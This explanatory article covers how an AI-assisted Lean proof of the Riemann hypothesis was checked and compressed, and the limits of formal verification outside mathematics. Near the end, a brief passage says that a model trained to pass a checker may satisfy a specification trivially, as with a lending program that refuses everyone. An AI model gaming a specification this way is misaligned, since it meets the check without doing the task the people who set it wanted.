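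Human referees struggle with proofs far shorter than Alpöge's. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. In 2003 Hales started a project to have a computer check it, which took until 2014. In the Riemann case, the code for the checker was published first.

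### What people still have to inspect

A proof checker establishes that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions. People still have to make sure that it is the right conclusion and that the assumptions are acceptable. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out what to ask in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a week before Alpöge's announcement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on 21 November, goes through his questions and certifies the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

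| To inspect | What could go wrong | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | It says something easier than the famous problem | It is the one already in Mathlib, and two tools confirmed the match |
| Definitions | A familiar name has an unusual meaning | Experts had vetted them, and the copy of Mathlib was the official one |
| Axioms | The author has assumed the hard part | The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
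| Checker | A bug lets a false proof through | Several separately written checkers accepted the proof |

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a statement can go wrong. The theorem says that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. His Lean version omits the requirement that the numbers be positive. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. For example, if someone accidentally restricted the theorem to values of *n* that are both above 3 and below 3, it would be easy to prove, because there are no such values.

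For the Riemann hypothesis, reviewers had to read one line, which in ordinary notation is

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq 1,\quad s \neq -2, -4, -6, \dots \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

It excludes *s* = 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year earlier, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit their proof.

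Other famous problems are much harder to state. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of code that Mathlib does not yet contain. The company Axiom Math has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

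Axioms need inspecting because Lean lets an author assume anything. An author could write the single line `axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis` to assume the hypothesis instead of proving it, and the program would still compile. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so this kind of cheating is easy to detect.

The checker is software too, and Lean's has had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Programmers have therefore written other checkers in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. The reviewers also ran the checks on an exported file that contained the proof but no runnable code, in case the original included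 malicious code.

The exported file was 62 gigabytes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche checked it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on a large computer, and that another checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026), a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that neither Lean's kernel nor nanoda found any errors.

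Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to help run their checks. A kernel gives the same result whoever starts it, so using Claude to help check Claude's proof isn't circular. Rubinstein published his scripts so that others could repeat the work, and dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file.

### 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 without such a certificate for the whole collection. About 45 per cent came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts without Lean code because of a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus. A human reader can easily miss this kind of error, but a kernel would reject it.

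A paper with Lean code had not necessarily had its main result checked either. Xena counts around 38 papers whose code does not state their main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers and never claimed that it covered every main result, but a reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" might have assumed that it did. Buzzard had no reason to think that the remaining code would fail his tests, but in many cases nobody had yet run those tests.

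### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge's code was hard to read even by the standards of machine-written proofs. It was about seven times the size of Mathlib and had almost no comments. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as writing, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." He also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but later said this was a joke.

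Volunteers who tried to shorten the code found that the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of it. The rest built the mathematical tools the argument needed, many of them new to Lean. Automatically deleting everything unused would have shortened the code by at most 8 per cent, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, and the trimmed version never compiled.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten proof in two editions. The edition for readers had about 300,000 lines, and the other was as compact as they could make it.

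| | Original | Compact edition |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17 million | About 76,000 |
| Files | 175,187 | 794 |
| Time to compile | 21 hours on a powerful server | 1 to 2 hours on an ordinary 12-core machine |
| Main theorems | Five | The same five |

Sernau's method was to replace each defined term with its full definition, which produced one long, flat argument. He and Claude could then remove steps that had been repeated in distant files and reorganize the result under new definitions. Some parts needed different mathematics. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while the people suggested directions.

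The rewriting removed more than 99 per cent of the code, and the next day Rubinstein confirmed that the compact edition proved exactly the same statements. Six kernels accepted it. Programmers can rarely change so much of a system and be sure of the effect. Anthropic's engineers had no comparable test when they added a length limit to Claude Code's instructions, because a kernel cannot check whether Claude Code writes good programs.

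The compact edition is also short enough for a person to read. At 300 lines an hour, the original would take one person about 32 years of full-time work and the compact edition about six weeks. The real time would be much longer, since a few lines of Lean can contain difficult mathematics. No mathematician had read the compact edition through when Sernau released it.

### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

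Most number theorists already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so learning that it is true changed their expectations very little. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had said in March that people value such problems partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. A proof checker can certify that a proof is correct without showing readers what that connection is.

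Mathematicians have begun to work it out. Rubinstein has outlined the argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. A central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by a very high power of a number but cannot be very large. For example, a whole number divisible by 2<sup>20</sup> must be zero if its size is less than 1,048,576. Combining the divisibility requirement with the limit on size eventually leads to the exponent ½.

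Rubinstein's longer guide, a 265-page draft, deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers and two smaller estimates. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen statements in the language of traditional number theory, none of which it proves outright. The kernels have verified the complete argument, but the guide does not yet explain to number theorists why those thirteen statements hold.

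There are also two much longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI models helped substantially with both, and with Rubinstein's guide. By the start of December, no one had completed an independent human review. A kernel cannot check an explanation in English, which may describe a different argument from the one in the code. This has already happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the code did contain a solution. OpenAI said its models might have produced two separate proofs.

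In a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Mathematicians usually expect an author to be able to answer questions about a proof. Alpöge says he intends to learn the argument and write it up properly. Publishing the code early did let others start on that work, and Sernau's shorter version appeared within five days.

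On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released a draft with nearly the opposite strengths. It presents a different proof, about 900 pages long, which he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. He can presumably explain his reasoning, and Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, found the proof credible and without major gaps. But the draft is incomplete, and other mathematicians have to check it by reading.

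A proof can also be both checked and understood. In October, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about where the zeros can lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had made sense of the proof.

Mathematicians can build on a result before they understand all of it. On 29 November, Axiom Math extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of functions. The new proof compiles, but it takes three published results as axioms, and someone still has to check that the axioms match those results.

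### Where there is no exact statement

This way of working depends on an exact definition of success, which few jobs outside mathematics have. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for over a century.

An engineer could have proved that the Waymo car in Austin never moves while its software detects a stop arm. But the engineer could not have proved that the software detects every stop arm, because nobody can define a stop arm in terms of camera pixels. A hospital could prove that a program never recommends more than the maximum dose for a patient's weight, though not that it recommends the best treatment. A checker can confirm that an invoice adds up, but not that a reply to the customer who disputes it is tactful, because tact has no formal definition.

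Some practical work has rules precise enough to formalise. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that engineers use formal verification to confirm that chip designs work, and that researchers in France have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Benefit rules specify what an official should pay in each case, so a program's calculation can be right or wrong in a way that a driving decision often cannot.

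Even when a specification is possible, a model may satisfy it in an unhelpful way. Suppose a bank asks for a lending program and a proof that nobody with an income below €30,000 gets a loan. A program that refuses everyone meets this requirement, and the proof is very short, so the bank would also have to specify who must be accepted. The more a model is trained to get programs past the checker, the more carefully people need to write the specification.

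In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues tested how well language models can write software of this kind. They collected 12,504 formal specifications and had the models write programs to meet them, along with proofs that a checker would accept.

| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Rust, with the Verus checker | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

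Dafny was designed for writing verified programs and finds much of each proof automatically, while in Lean the model must supply more of the proof. These figures are from 2025, before Claude produced millions of lines of valid Lean, so current models would probably do much better. Adding an English description of the task did not significantly improve the results, presumably because the formal specification already contained what the model needed. A bank or hospital that wanted to use this method would usually start with only the English description.
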